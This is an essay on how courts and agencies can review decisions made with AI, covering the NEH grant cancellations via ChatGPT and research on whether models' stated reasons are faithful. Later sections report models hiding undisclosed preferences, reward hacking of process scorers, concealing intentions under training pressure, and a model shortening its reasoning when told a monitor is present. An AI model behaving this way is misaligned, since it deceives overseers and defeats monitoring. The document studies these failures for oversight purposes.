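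The case for deference applies less well to AI systems. Judges defer to agencies partly because agencies have expertise and partly because Congress gave them the choice. An AI system can demonstrate expertise in tests, but no test can establish that Congress gave it the choice. Rehnquist's argument about elections doesn't apply to AI systems at all. An official may weigh safety against cost differently because voters chose a new president, but a software update doesn't give an AI adviser the same justification.

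Some of what court review achieves also depends on having a person to blame. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021) interprets two rulings against the Trump administration as attempts to make it defend its choices publicly so that voters could judge them. Caputo similarly distinguishes understanding a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. An agency could explain an AI system's part in a rule well enough to satisfy a court and still fall short on accountability. *Machine Rulemaking*, a *Harvard Law Review* note, also identifies this risk.

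Sending a decision back is also a weaker deterrent to careless reasoning when an AI system wrote the reasons. When a court sent back the SEC's decision, the agency had to re-examine it and put its name to a new theory. The effort and embarrassment of doing so give officials a reason to get a decision right the first time. An AI system could rewrite its reasons with almost no effort until one version passed. A reviewer who rejects an AI system's work should therefore return it to a named official, who has to decide again and answer for the result.

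## Reviewing decisions that an agency made with AI

A court that reviews an agency's decision has to know the agency's reasons. If an AI model produced the decision, the agency could offer several things as its reasons. It could argue from the evidence, such as river records that show a 10% chance of a flood. It could submit the model's own explanation. Or it could give second-order evidence, which concerns how people built and tested the model rather than the reasons for a particular output. For example, the agency could say, "Our model recommends the flood barrier, and it was right in 95% of test cases."

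Courts already know how to review an argument from the evidence, and the explanation a model gives may have little to do with how it reached its output. The legal debate has therefore mostly been about whether second-order evidence is enough.

### The case for second-order evidence

The law professor Cary Coglianese and his co-author David Lehr think courts can review decisions that an agency made with AI. *Machine Rulemaking*, the *Harvard Law Review* note of May 2025, sets out their argument before disputing it. Engineers usually cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, but they can describe almost everything else about it, including the data it learned from, what it predicts, how it fits into the agency's work and how often it erred in tests. A court can use this information to judge whether the agency built the model sensibly and gave it data on the factors that the law makes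 relevant. The agency can also explain why it uses a model. Together, these explanations would supply the rational connection between facts and choice that *State Farm* requires. Courts also defer most to agencies on highly technical questions, and they have never needed to "peer into the minds of government administrators".

A court doesn't look inside an official's head, but it still has the official's argument for the particular decision and can compare that argument with the record. If the court has only second-order evidence, such as evidence that the AI adviser is usually reliable, it has a reason to trust the adviser but no argument for the specific advice.

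### Three imaginary rules

How much this matters depends on how the agency uses the model. The Harvard note analyzes three hypothetical rules, all based on predictive models rather than chatbots.

| Agency | What the model finds or does | What the agency then requires | Can the agency justify it without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Flags many firms that lend securities for short periods as likely to break the rules | Those firms must disclose more | Yes, past enforcement cases show the same pattern |
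| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Predicts serious harm to children from drugs that people swallow, with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients | Makers of such drugs must do more testing and disclosure | No, nobody knows why the combination would be dangerous, and past data do not confirm it |
| Social Security Administration | Predicts whether officials would approve a disability claim | The model approves the likeliest claims and moves the least likely to the back of the queue | Only the decision to use a model, not the result of each claim |

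The securities rule raises no new problem. The agency used the model to get suggestions about where to look and then looked for itself, so a court can review the agency's findings in the usual way.

The only evidence for the drug rule is the model's good record in earlier tests, which can mislead. Suppose the FDA tested the model on 1,000 drugs and it was right about 950 of them. If only ten of the 1,000 had all three features, the model could have been wrong about all ten and still have scored 95%. A court should ask for the model's score on drugs like those the rule covers. If there are too few such drugs to give a score, the agency has very little evidence for this rule, however good the model is in general.

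Still, the FDA would only be asking for more tests, which would show whether the danger is real. Second-order evidence seems good enough to justify that demand, though it would be a poor basis for banning the drugs.

The difficulty with disability claims is deciding which answers to count as correct. The model learned from officials' past decisions, and in the note's example it matched human accuracy on the claims it rated very likely or very unlikely to succeed. But if accuracy means agreement with past decisions, and officials used to be too harsh on claimants with back pain, a model that is equally harsh will score well.

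### How a careful design can still go wrong

The note's central objection is that an agency can design a model carefully and still get arbitrary outputs from it. Its real-world example is a recruiting tool that Amazon spent several years building. After a year, the team discovered that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, because most of the CVs it had learned from were men's. The engineers stopped it from using those terms, but they could not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and they eventually scrapped it. Amazon noticed the problem, but a model that slowly gets worse at predicting the risks of new drugs might show no sign of it for years.

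A model can also give almost no weight to something that the law requires the agency to consider. Suppose a statute lists three factors, and the FDA trains a model on data about all three. The model may still put 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or infer a forbidden fourth factor from the rest of the data. An official who did this would fail the test in *State Farm*, but the agency's description of its training data would still look proper.

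Engineers can test whether an input matters by changing it, leaving the others alone and seeing whether the prediction changes. The note therefore goes too far when it concludes that nobody could tell which inputs mattered. If engineers vary the third factor across thousands of cases and the prediction never changes, the model is not using it. This check takes little work, and a court could reasonably expect it. It works less well for the forbidden factor, because several permitted inputs together can act as a proxy for it.

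Judges may struggle with such evidence. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a court reviewed a conventional model of the beluga whale population in an Alaskan inlet. Each variable stood for something in the world, such as how many belugas killer whales eat, so the judge could consider whether the assumptions were reasonable without following the statistics. The note warns that with machine learning, judges would instead have to choose between optimisation algorithms. That seems avoidable, because judges could ask whether the test cases resembled the real ones, which is also a question about the world and probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

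Defenders of the models reply that the law routinely tolerates human discretion. Congress or an agency may let officials weigh several vague factors, and no court can guarantee that they will do it sensibly. The note answers that officials expect to have to explain themselves and have some idea of fairness and of what disability benefits are for. A model might start delaying only the claims of people called Daniel, but an official who noticed himself doing that would know something had gone wrong.

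The note also questions whether courts should defer to agencies on these models at all. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court deferred to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a question that was within the agency's expertise and that nobody could answer with certainty. The FDA is expert in drugs, but building a model takes expertise in computer science. An agency may also use a complicated model to answer a question that has a definite answer, such as the date of a claimant's last medical appointment, which is recorded in the file.

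According to the note, the FDA still knows more about models than a judge does, but a computer scientist who comments on the proposed rule may know more than either. So courts should defer to the agency on the science if they must, but insist that it answer the comments.

### Checking a rule after it takes effect

Some faults appear only in use, so the note also proposes two checks after a rule takes effect. Agencies would publish regular reports, perhaps every year, on the models they use, their error rates, the pattern of their decisions and any strange outputs. People could then challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model, as well as its original decision to adopt it.

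This is still a way of judging the process, because an agency already knows about last year's errors when it decides to keep a model.

The proposal suits disability claims best. The agency handles millions a year, so an odd pattern would show up quickly. Officials also eventually decide the delayed claims, which tests the model's predictions as long as the officials don't know why those claims arrived late. Wrong approvals are harder to catch because nobody appeals against receiving money, so the agency would have to send a random sample of approvals to human examiners. The proposal is less suited to a single large choice, such as a flood barrier, because there would be almost nothing to count in an annual report.

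Congress could create these duties by statute, though that is unlikely according to the note. Under existing law, people can use the comment period to ask an agency to commit to such reports, and the agency would have to give a reasonable answer if it refused. They can also petition the agency to repeal a rule and sue if it denies the petition. But courts review those denials very leniently, so a challenge would probably succeed only if the model had failed so badly that the agency would want to drop it anyway.

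### The cancelled humanities grants

In May 2026, a court case tested some of these ideas. In early April 2025, the government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds historical, literary and philosophical work. The grants were worth over $100 million. Scholars' associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) records how the government chose which grants to cancel.

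President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or handled grants before.

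Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

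| Project | Answer | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How the plastics industry changed city building and waste codes | Yes | The industry influenced city officials, "#DEI" |
| Saving recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Yes | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
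| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises Chinese American veterans |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It "focuses on veterans" |

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used for choosing grants. The cancellation lists came to include about 1,477 grants, 1,057 of them marked as DEI. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

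Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT. He could see that some of them made no sense and asked Fox to spare the grants whose own "DEI rationale" showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The letters cited the agency's changed priorities and the President's agenda, so grant holders could not have learned from them how the government had picked their projects for cancellation.

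### What the court decided

A model's classifications become the government's own once officials act on them. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant for that reason.

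The judge ruled against the government on three grounds. Cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint, or because the Biden administration had awarded them, violated the First Amendment. Using race, religion, sex and similar traits to select grants violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given that authority to NEH's chairperson.

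The judge did not rule on the plaintiffs' claim that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had left it unclear whether her court could hear that claim, and the other grounds already gave the plaintiffs the same relief. So the case does not establish what counts as a reasoned explanation when a model makes the choice. The closest it comes is the equal-protection ruling, which adds that the cancellations would have failed even the most lenient constitutional test, because the government's stated aim of cutting waste did not distinguish the Chinese American veterans from the Texan ones.

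The government also relied on Rehnquist's remark in *State Farm* that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently. McMahon replied that Rehnquist had allowed this only if the agency stayed within the limits set by Congress. Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, but DOGE had treated those subjects as grounds for cancellation.

The government would still have lost with a better model, although the Roman laws do suggest that the classifier was bad. The court held that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", since cancelling a grant for its viewpoint is unlawful even if the agency has identified the viewpoint perfectly. Tests can show that a model applies a criterion accurately, but not that the agency was allowed to use that criterion, which is a limit of second-order evidence that the Harvard note's examples do not bring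 out.

### Why the stored prompts mattered

The government at first gave the court 27 documents and presented them as the complete record of the decision. None mentioned ChatGPT, keyword searches or who had chosen the grants. The judge ordered the government to produce the rest, about 3,700 documents, and allowed the plaintiffs to question the officials.

In 2025, before the new evidence came out, the same judge had found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but had not shown that they were likely to win on DOGE's lack of authority. They later won that point with the emails and testimony. They added the equal-protection claim during the final round of argument, relying mainly on the keyword lists and ChatGPT's stored answers. The duty to hand over a full record comes from the same statute as arbitrary-and-capricious review, so the statute had a large effect on the case even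 though the court never applied its best-known test.

Ascher (2026) observes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that such frank evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Officials seldom write down that they are rejecting a project because it concerns Black history. Here, a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers to Fox's question recorded something close to that hundreds of times. In this respect, using AI made the decision easier to review than one made in a meeting would have been.

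This may not last, because the next official can word the question more carefully or keep the conversation out of the agency's files. The 27 documents suggest that a court cannot count on an agency to disclose its prompts voluntarily, so the duty to store them has to apply before anyone sues.

McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted a yes and given one. That is possible, since chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the judge offers it as a guess. ChatGPT did answer no about the Texan veterans. A simple test would be to run the same descriptions again with a neutral question, which is possible only because Fox's wording survives.

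### AI in rulemaking

Agencies are applying language models to regulations as well as grants. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy organisation Governing for Impact, traces the idea to November 2024, when Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy proposed using AI to cut federal rules. He writes that since January 2025, DOGE and other agencies have tried to use language models to undo large numbers of regulations with barely any human oversight. Caputo cites an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that directs agencies to "accelerate" their use of AI generally.

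The airbag case showed that an agency has to explain a repeal too. An agency that used a model to sort thousands of regulations into "keep" and "cancel" from short summaries would repeat Fox's method on rules that protect people's savings or prevent train derailments.

Ascher thinks language models could be good at reviewing research, setting out competing views, finding weaknesses in a draft rule and drafting analyses. He accepts their use if agencies train staff about the models' known faults, adopt procedures against flattery and invented facts, and use a model only as far as an accountable official can meaningfully check its work. If checking an output is impractical, the model may be unsuitable for the task.

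By that standard, the securities rule is fine and the drug rule is doubtful. In Fox's project, officials could check the model's work, since NEH's staff had already rated the grants and its acting chairman had objected to the explanations. The project fails because DOGE overruled them. Requiring that an official be able to check the model's work achieves little unless the official also has the power to reject it.

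### Caputo's three proposals

Caputo wants to build the checks into administrative law. His first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", which would extend an agency's record to the AI systems behind a decision. It would document what each system is for, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and which version the agency used. An accurate dossier for the humanities grants would have shown that nobody had defined DEI or tested any of the answers.

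Caputo would also require a new round of procedure when a model changes materially. If an agency's rule says that a model will sort disability claims, replacing the model can change which claimants wait without changing the rule's text. His "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update amounts to amending the rule.

The hard part is deciding what to measure, because a total can stay the same while the people affected change. Suppose the Social Security Administration gets 2 million claims a year and its model delays 10% of them, or 200,000. An update also delays 200,000, but 60,000 of those people would not have waited under the old model, and 60,000 others no longer have to. The update has changed the treatment of 120,000 people. An agency should run both versions on the same claims and count the decisions that differ. It should also do this when it changes the wording of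 the question it gives the model. If Fox had asked whether each project was *mainly* about DEI, the same model would presumably have given him a much shorter list.

If a strict trigger required another round of public comment for every correction, an agency might leave a faulty model running rather than fix it. The agency would probably need a way to make urgent repairs first and hear comments afterwards.

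The most ambitious proposal is "deference to audit". Judges would check whether an agency had audited its AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer to it if it had, rather than relying on its expertise. He expects this to hold down the cost of oversight because one audit can serve many decisions. It would also address the Harvard note's objection that the FDA has no special expertise in building models, since the agency would have to earn deference by testing them.

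### An audited system is not a reasoned decision

An audit measures how a system performs across many cases, but a person who goes to court is usually challenging a single decision. Suppose auditors test the flood adviser on 1,000 past decisions and find its analysis sound in 970. The city then follows its advice on a barrier, and that advice turns out to be based on records from the wrong river. The audit was accurate and the system is good, but its analysis was wrong in this case. Under *Chenery*, an agency has to defend a decision with the reasons it gave when it made the decision. It could say "our system is usually right" in defence of any decision the system makes, including the wrong ones.

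Caputo can partly answer this objection, because the dossier would add to the ordinary record rather than replace it. When an agency makes a very large number of similar decisions, an audit can also find things that reviewing a single case would miss. For example, someone who read only the file on the Chinese American veterans would not have known that the Texan veterans got a different answer.

It would be sensible for courts to defer only on the questions that the auditors tested. An audit of the drug model's predictions for adults would not justify deferring to the FDA on a rule about children, and a test of whether ChatGPT could recognise DEI would have no bearing on whether the government may cancel grants for it. The agency would still have to explain the particular decision. If a hydrologist objected that the records came from the wrong river, the agency could not answer by handing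 over a copy of the audit.

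## Whether stated reasons can be trusted

An agency that has to justify a decision will often start from the explanation its AI system wrote. That explanation can be worthless in two ways, which need different tests. An AI flood adviser that secretly favours the mayor's voters can write a flawless cost-benefit analysis that played no part in its decision. An adviser trained to please a scorer may have no hidden preference but still write confident nonsense.

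### Changing one fact

Researchers can't easily read a model's internal reasoning, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. If a fact influenced a decision, changing it should sometimes change the decision, and faithful reasons should mention that fact.

Suppose a city suspects that its flood adviser favours districts that vote for the mayor. How a district votes doesn't affect whether its river floods. The city takes 1,000 barrier proposals, writes two versions of each that are identical except for one sentence saying whether the district backed the mayor or the opposition, and asks the adviser about all 2,000.

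| Advice on the two versions | Proposals |
|---|---|
| The same both times | 960 |
| Build only if the district backed the mayor | 32 |
| Build only if the district backed the opposition | 8 |

The 40 changes prove nothing by themselves. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as proof that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and these did not. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, measures the imbalance:

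(32 − 8)² / (32 + 8) = 14.4.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 14.4 less than once in 5,000 tests. So the vote is affecting the advice. The city then reads the reasons the adviser gave for the 40 proposals where its advice changed. If the adviser cites the vote in only three, it is using a factor it does not disclose. If it cites the vote in 35, its stated reasons are faithful, but the city should still stop using the adviser.

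The city should also vary a fact that ought to change the recommendation. If it lowers the stated yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 3%, the expected benefit of the barrier falls from 200 million to 60 million, which is less than the 100 million cost. An adviser that still recommends building was not relying on the multiplication it wrote down. Lowering the chance to 8% would not test this, because the barrier would still be worth building.

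This shows that the adviser is biased, but not which proposals the vote decided, because perhaps eight of the 32 changed by chance. To test a single decision that a resident challenges, the city could run that proposal 50 times with each sentence. If the adviser recommended building 46 times for the mayor's district and 31 times for the opposition's, the resident would have a strong case.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran paired tests of this kind on seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In one loan test, they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where its decision changed, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable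 concern in one version and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other, an inconsistency that a reviewer who saw only one of the answers would have missed.

### Other ways for the text to mislead

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three forms of unfaithfulness, including reasons invented after the decision, each of which needs its own test. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before it answers.

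| What goes wrong | A flood-barrier example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons for it | It favours barriers and finds a case for this one | Change a fact and see whether the reasons mention it |
| Writing helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | The text discusses rainfall while the network weighs house prices | Cut or alter the text and see whether the answer changes |
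| The wording carries a hidden code | A choice of synonyms stores a number | Reword the text and see whether the model does worse |

Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results for the full set.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed a version of the cutting test that stops a model's reasoning at various points and makes it answer immediately. A model that has copied a leaked answer can give it almost from the start, while a model that works the problem out needs most of its reasoning first. The researchers trained models to exploit leaked answers and scored each method of catching them from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed cheats and false accusations. On mathematics problems, the cutting test scored close to 1, and a larger AI model that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming problems, the cutting test scored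 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1, because the written reasoning looked normal.

An adviser that settles on "build" before it reaches the damage estimate would look suspicious on this test, but an early answer can have an innocent explanation. A 10% chance of losing 2 billion makes a 100 million barrier a fairly easy choice, and an experienced engineer would also see the answer quickly. The city would need to compare the adviser's behaviour here with how it handles equally easy cases where it has nothing to gain from a shortcut.

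### How often models leave out what moved them

Many of the published figures come from hint tests. A researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B, and looks at the cases where the model switches to B. A faithful explanation would mention the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in tests Chen and colleagues ran in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their explanations mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

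Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points, so a model's rank may also depend on the method used.

A more useful result for public bodies is that, by a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' private working mentioned using the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. A decision record that stores only the finished memo would therefore lose much of the evidence. But the city may not be able to get the working. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

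*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several rival AI companies and other institutions, gives a reason to hope that models' stated reasons are more faithful to their actual reasoning on harder tasks. Most current models can do only a limited amount of computation before they have to write something down, so on a hard enough task the text serves as their working memory. On easier tasks, they may write out their reasoning only because they tend to, and that tendency could disappear. Korbak and colleagues present no measurements of faithfulness, and they expect the text to be incomplete even when a model needs it.

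A flood analysis probably contains both kinds of reasoning. The adviser may have to write out the damage estimate for 4,000 houses to get the total right, but it can say yes or no without writing out any reasoning. The sums could therefore be faithful even if the recommendation came from something other than its stated reasons.

The hopeful argument has also weakened since 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. Davies and Bearman add that the range of tasks Astra can do without writing any reasoning has grown greatly. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, telling Astra in one test that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

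OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes and found that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. The results on evading monitors come largely from tests that told Astra to evade them, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still legible and informative.

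### Do the reasons predict the next decision?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think these tests give too bleak a picture because they only look for failures. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

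If observers predict an adviser's next recommendation correctly 80% of the time without its reasons and 84% of the time with them, having the reasons cuts their errors by 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the reduction ranged from 11% to 37% when other AI models were the observers. These observers also did better with a model's own explanation than with one that a different model, even a stronger one, had written for the same answer. That suggests the explanations contain some self-knowledge.

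Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction about what the model would do. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, which contradicted that principle.

For a public body, whether an AI adviser's stated reasons predict its other advice may be a more useful test than whether they perfectly describe what happened inside the network. A city that reads "we recommend barriers whose expected benefit exceeds their cost" should be able to work out what the adviser would tell the town downstream. If the adviser follows a different rule there, the stated reason was not its policy, even if it fitted the city's case well.

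### People do this too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people heavily favoured the one on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched what outsiders would have guessed, which suggests that people were guessing too. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study did a little better than that, although predicting answers about heart disease is very different from explaining a choice of stockings.

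The shoppers were presumably sincere. Officials sometimes give a reason they know is not the real one, which lawyers call a pretext. The Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's summary of the case (2019), he had started work on the question a week after taking office, with no concern for voting rights, and his staff tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on the voting-rights explanation.

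The Court sent the decision back. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) quotes the Court's finding that "the evidence tells a story that does not match the explanation". The law firm Gibson Dunn, in its note on the case (2019), says the Court found the rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. An evaluator who examined only the Secretary's memo would have approved it.

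Justice Samuel Alito objected that courts have no business asking whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. He has a point, since officials often have several motives, and a judge who looks for bad ones will usually find one. If the stated reason justifies the decision, it may not seem to matter whether anyone believed it.

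Whether a stated reason is the real one matters to anyone who wants to change the decision. If a flood adviser cites an estimate but bases the advice on votes, a hydrologist who corrects the estimate will not change the advice. Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar argument for the majority in the Supreme Court's ruling on the census citizenship question. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes him as saying that accepting contrived reasons would "defeat the purpose of the enterprise", because people need genuine reasons to scrutinise. Five days after the ruling, the Justice Department announced that the census form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

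An AI system is easier to investigate than Ross in one respect, because an auditor can remove the stated reason and rerun the decision to see whether it changes. Nobody could rerun Ross's decision without the Justice Department's request to see whether he still wanted the question. But Ross needed help from his staff and other agencies, and their efforts left evidence. A model can produce a pretext without anyone's help, so it may not leave that kind of evidence.

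### What happens when reasons earn the reward

The stated reasons so far have been misleading but competent, but training can also degrade the reasons themselves. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and trained it only to raise its score from a process reward model, which scores the steps of an argument. They summarise the result as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The two reward models they used produced quite different failures.

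| Scorer | Score after training | Correct answers | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at best | Elaborate but flawed mathematics |
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0% | One sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step |

To find out how much of the Skywork gain was style, the researchers had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained model had scored 0.246 on a fresh set of problems and the trained one scored 0.641. After rewording, the score fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for

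(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43,

or 43% of the gain. The rest survived rewording, but it can hardly have been good mathematics when nearly all the answers in training were wrong.

The Qwen scorer had a different weakness. It rates a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so it gives full marks to an analysis that contains no claims.

A busy council could accept a flood report that shows either pattern. An adviser trained on the Skywork scorer might produce 60 pages of scenarios and sensitivity tables that multiply the chance of a three-metre flood by the damage from a four-metre one. An adviser trained on the Qwen scorer might write that the city should weigh costs, benefits and the views of residents.

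Some process scores may still be useful. The trained model was small and AIME problems are hard, so it had little chance of raising its score by reasoning better. A more capable model might have improved its reasoning as well as its style. But two details should worry anyone who plans to train a policy adviser this way. Rewording ordinary solutions had hardly changed either scorer's ratings, so a buyer who checked the scorers for a bias towards style before training would have been reassured. Tiwari and colleagues noticed the failure because they had an answer key, whereas a city training a flood adviser would see only the rising score.

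Penalising bad reasoning during training can lead a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does (Baker et al., 2025, cited in Davies and Bearman).

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not appear to make its stated reasons more trustworthy either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a model trained this way with a related model trained on examples, and found almost no difference in how openly their explanations discussed the factors behind loan decisions. The evidence is mixed on whether such training does harm.

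### Paperwork written to survive review

Officials face a similar incentive when courts judge them on their paperwork. Caputo calls the resulting delay, cost and "defensive documentation" a "scrutability tax" on agencies. The law requires only a concise general statement of a rule's basis and purpose, but the EPA's statement for its fine-particle limit ran to 200 pages. Caputo adds that lawsuits by affected parties have made such requirements more demanding over time.

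Long documents of this kind can resemble the elaborate mathematics that Skywork rewarded, but many of those 200 pages presumably answer real objections, and a court would punish the EPA for leaving out those answers. When an agency writes only that it has carefully considered all comments, it is giving the human version of the near-empty answer. Nobody can prove the statement false, and the hydrologist learns nothing from it about the river records.

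Even paperwork that people write to protect themselves from criticism gives a reviewer some information. An official who spends three months answering an objection probably thinks it is serious. An AI system can write the same answer in a minute, so a reviewer can't judge from its length how much thought went into the decision.

### Checking citations and varying facts

The cheapest defence is to check each citation against the record, which catches invented sources, misquoted figures and passages that don't support the claim.

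A citation can be correct without being faithful, because a model may already have its answer and attach whichever source looks suitable. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment lacked faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models with a better control. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. On one question, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and had cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

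This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three related models trained with rewards for correct answers were no better. The models were small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to the systems a government would buy.

How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants to know. If the cited report does give the river's flood risk as one year in ten, the city can rely on the figure even if the adviser got it from somewhere else. But the city can't conclude that the adviser would change its advice if the report turned out to be wrong. Checking citations also doesn't reveal sources the adviser left out.

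Varying the facts tests what the adviser relied on. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain traits, secretly in half the cases and openly in the rest. Their test detected 85% of the secret preferences and classified none of the open ones as secret. It can also find preferences that nobody expected. All the unstated preferences about sex that it detected favoured women, so an auditor who looked only for discrimination against women would have missed them.

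The main weakness is that a fact can't be varied until someone thinks of it. The city that tests whether votes influence its adviser will not discover that the adviser favours barriers made of a particular brand of concrete. AI models can suggest facts to test, but they can miss some too. It is also hard to change only one thing. A sentence about how a district votes may also indicate its income or age, and the adviser may be reacting to that instead. Arcuschin and colleagues had to discard 42% of their candidate factors because the altered texts were not clean enough. If the changes make a case look artificial, the model may also detect that it is being tested, which Korbak and colleagues say can affect how models behave.

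### Critics and checks kept out of training

Another defence is an independent critic, a person or another AI model whose job is to find faults in the argument. Critics are well suited to catching the failures that Tiwari and colleagues found. A competent one would notice that the 60-page report mixes two floods and that the one-line report contains no analysis. DeepSeek's mathematical verifier, which had to list real faults as well as give a score, suggests that developers can train AI models to find faults fairly well.

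A critic that reads only the finished argument can't tell when a good argument had no influence on the decision, which is why the reader in the programming test scored below 0.1. Critics can also develop the same blind spots as the models they score, as each adapts to the other, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking. An AI judge also inherits the biases of the model it is built on. Tiwari and colleagues found that their two scorers failed in different ways, so they suggest combining scorers with complementary strengths. A city should choose a critic from a different developer, give it the evidence file, and ask it what the report leaves out. Someone must then be willing to read the objections, and the adviser may also have learned to answer them persuasively.

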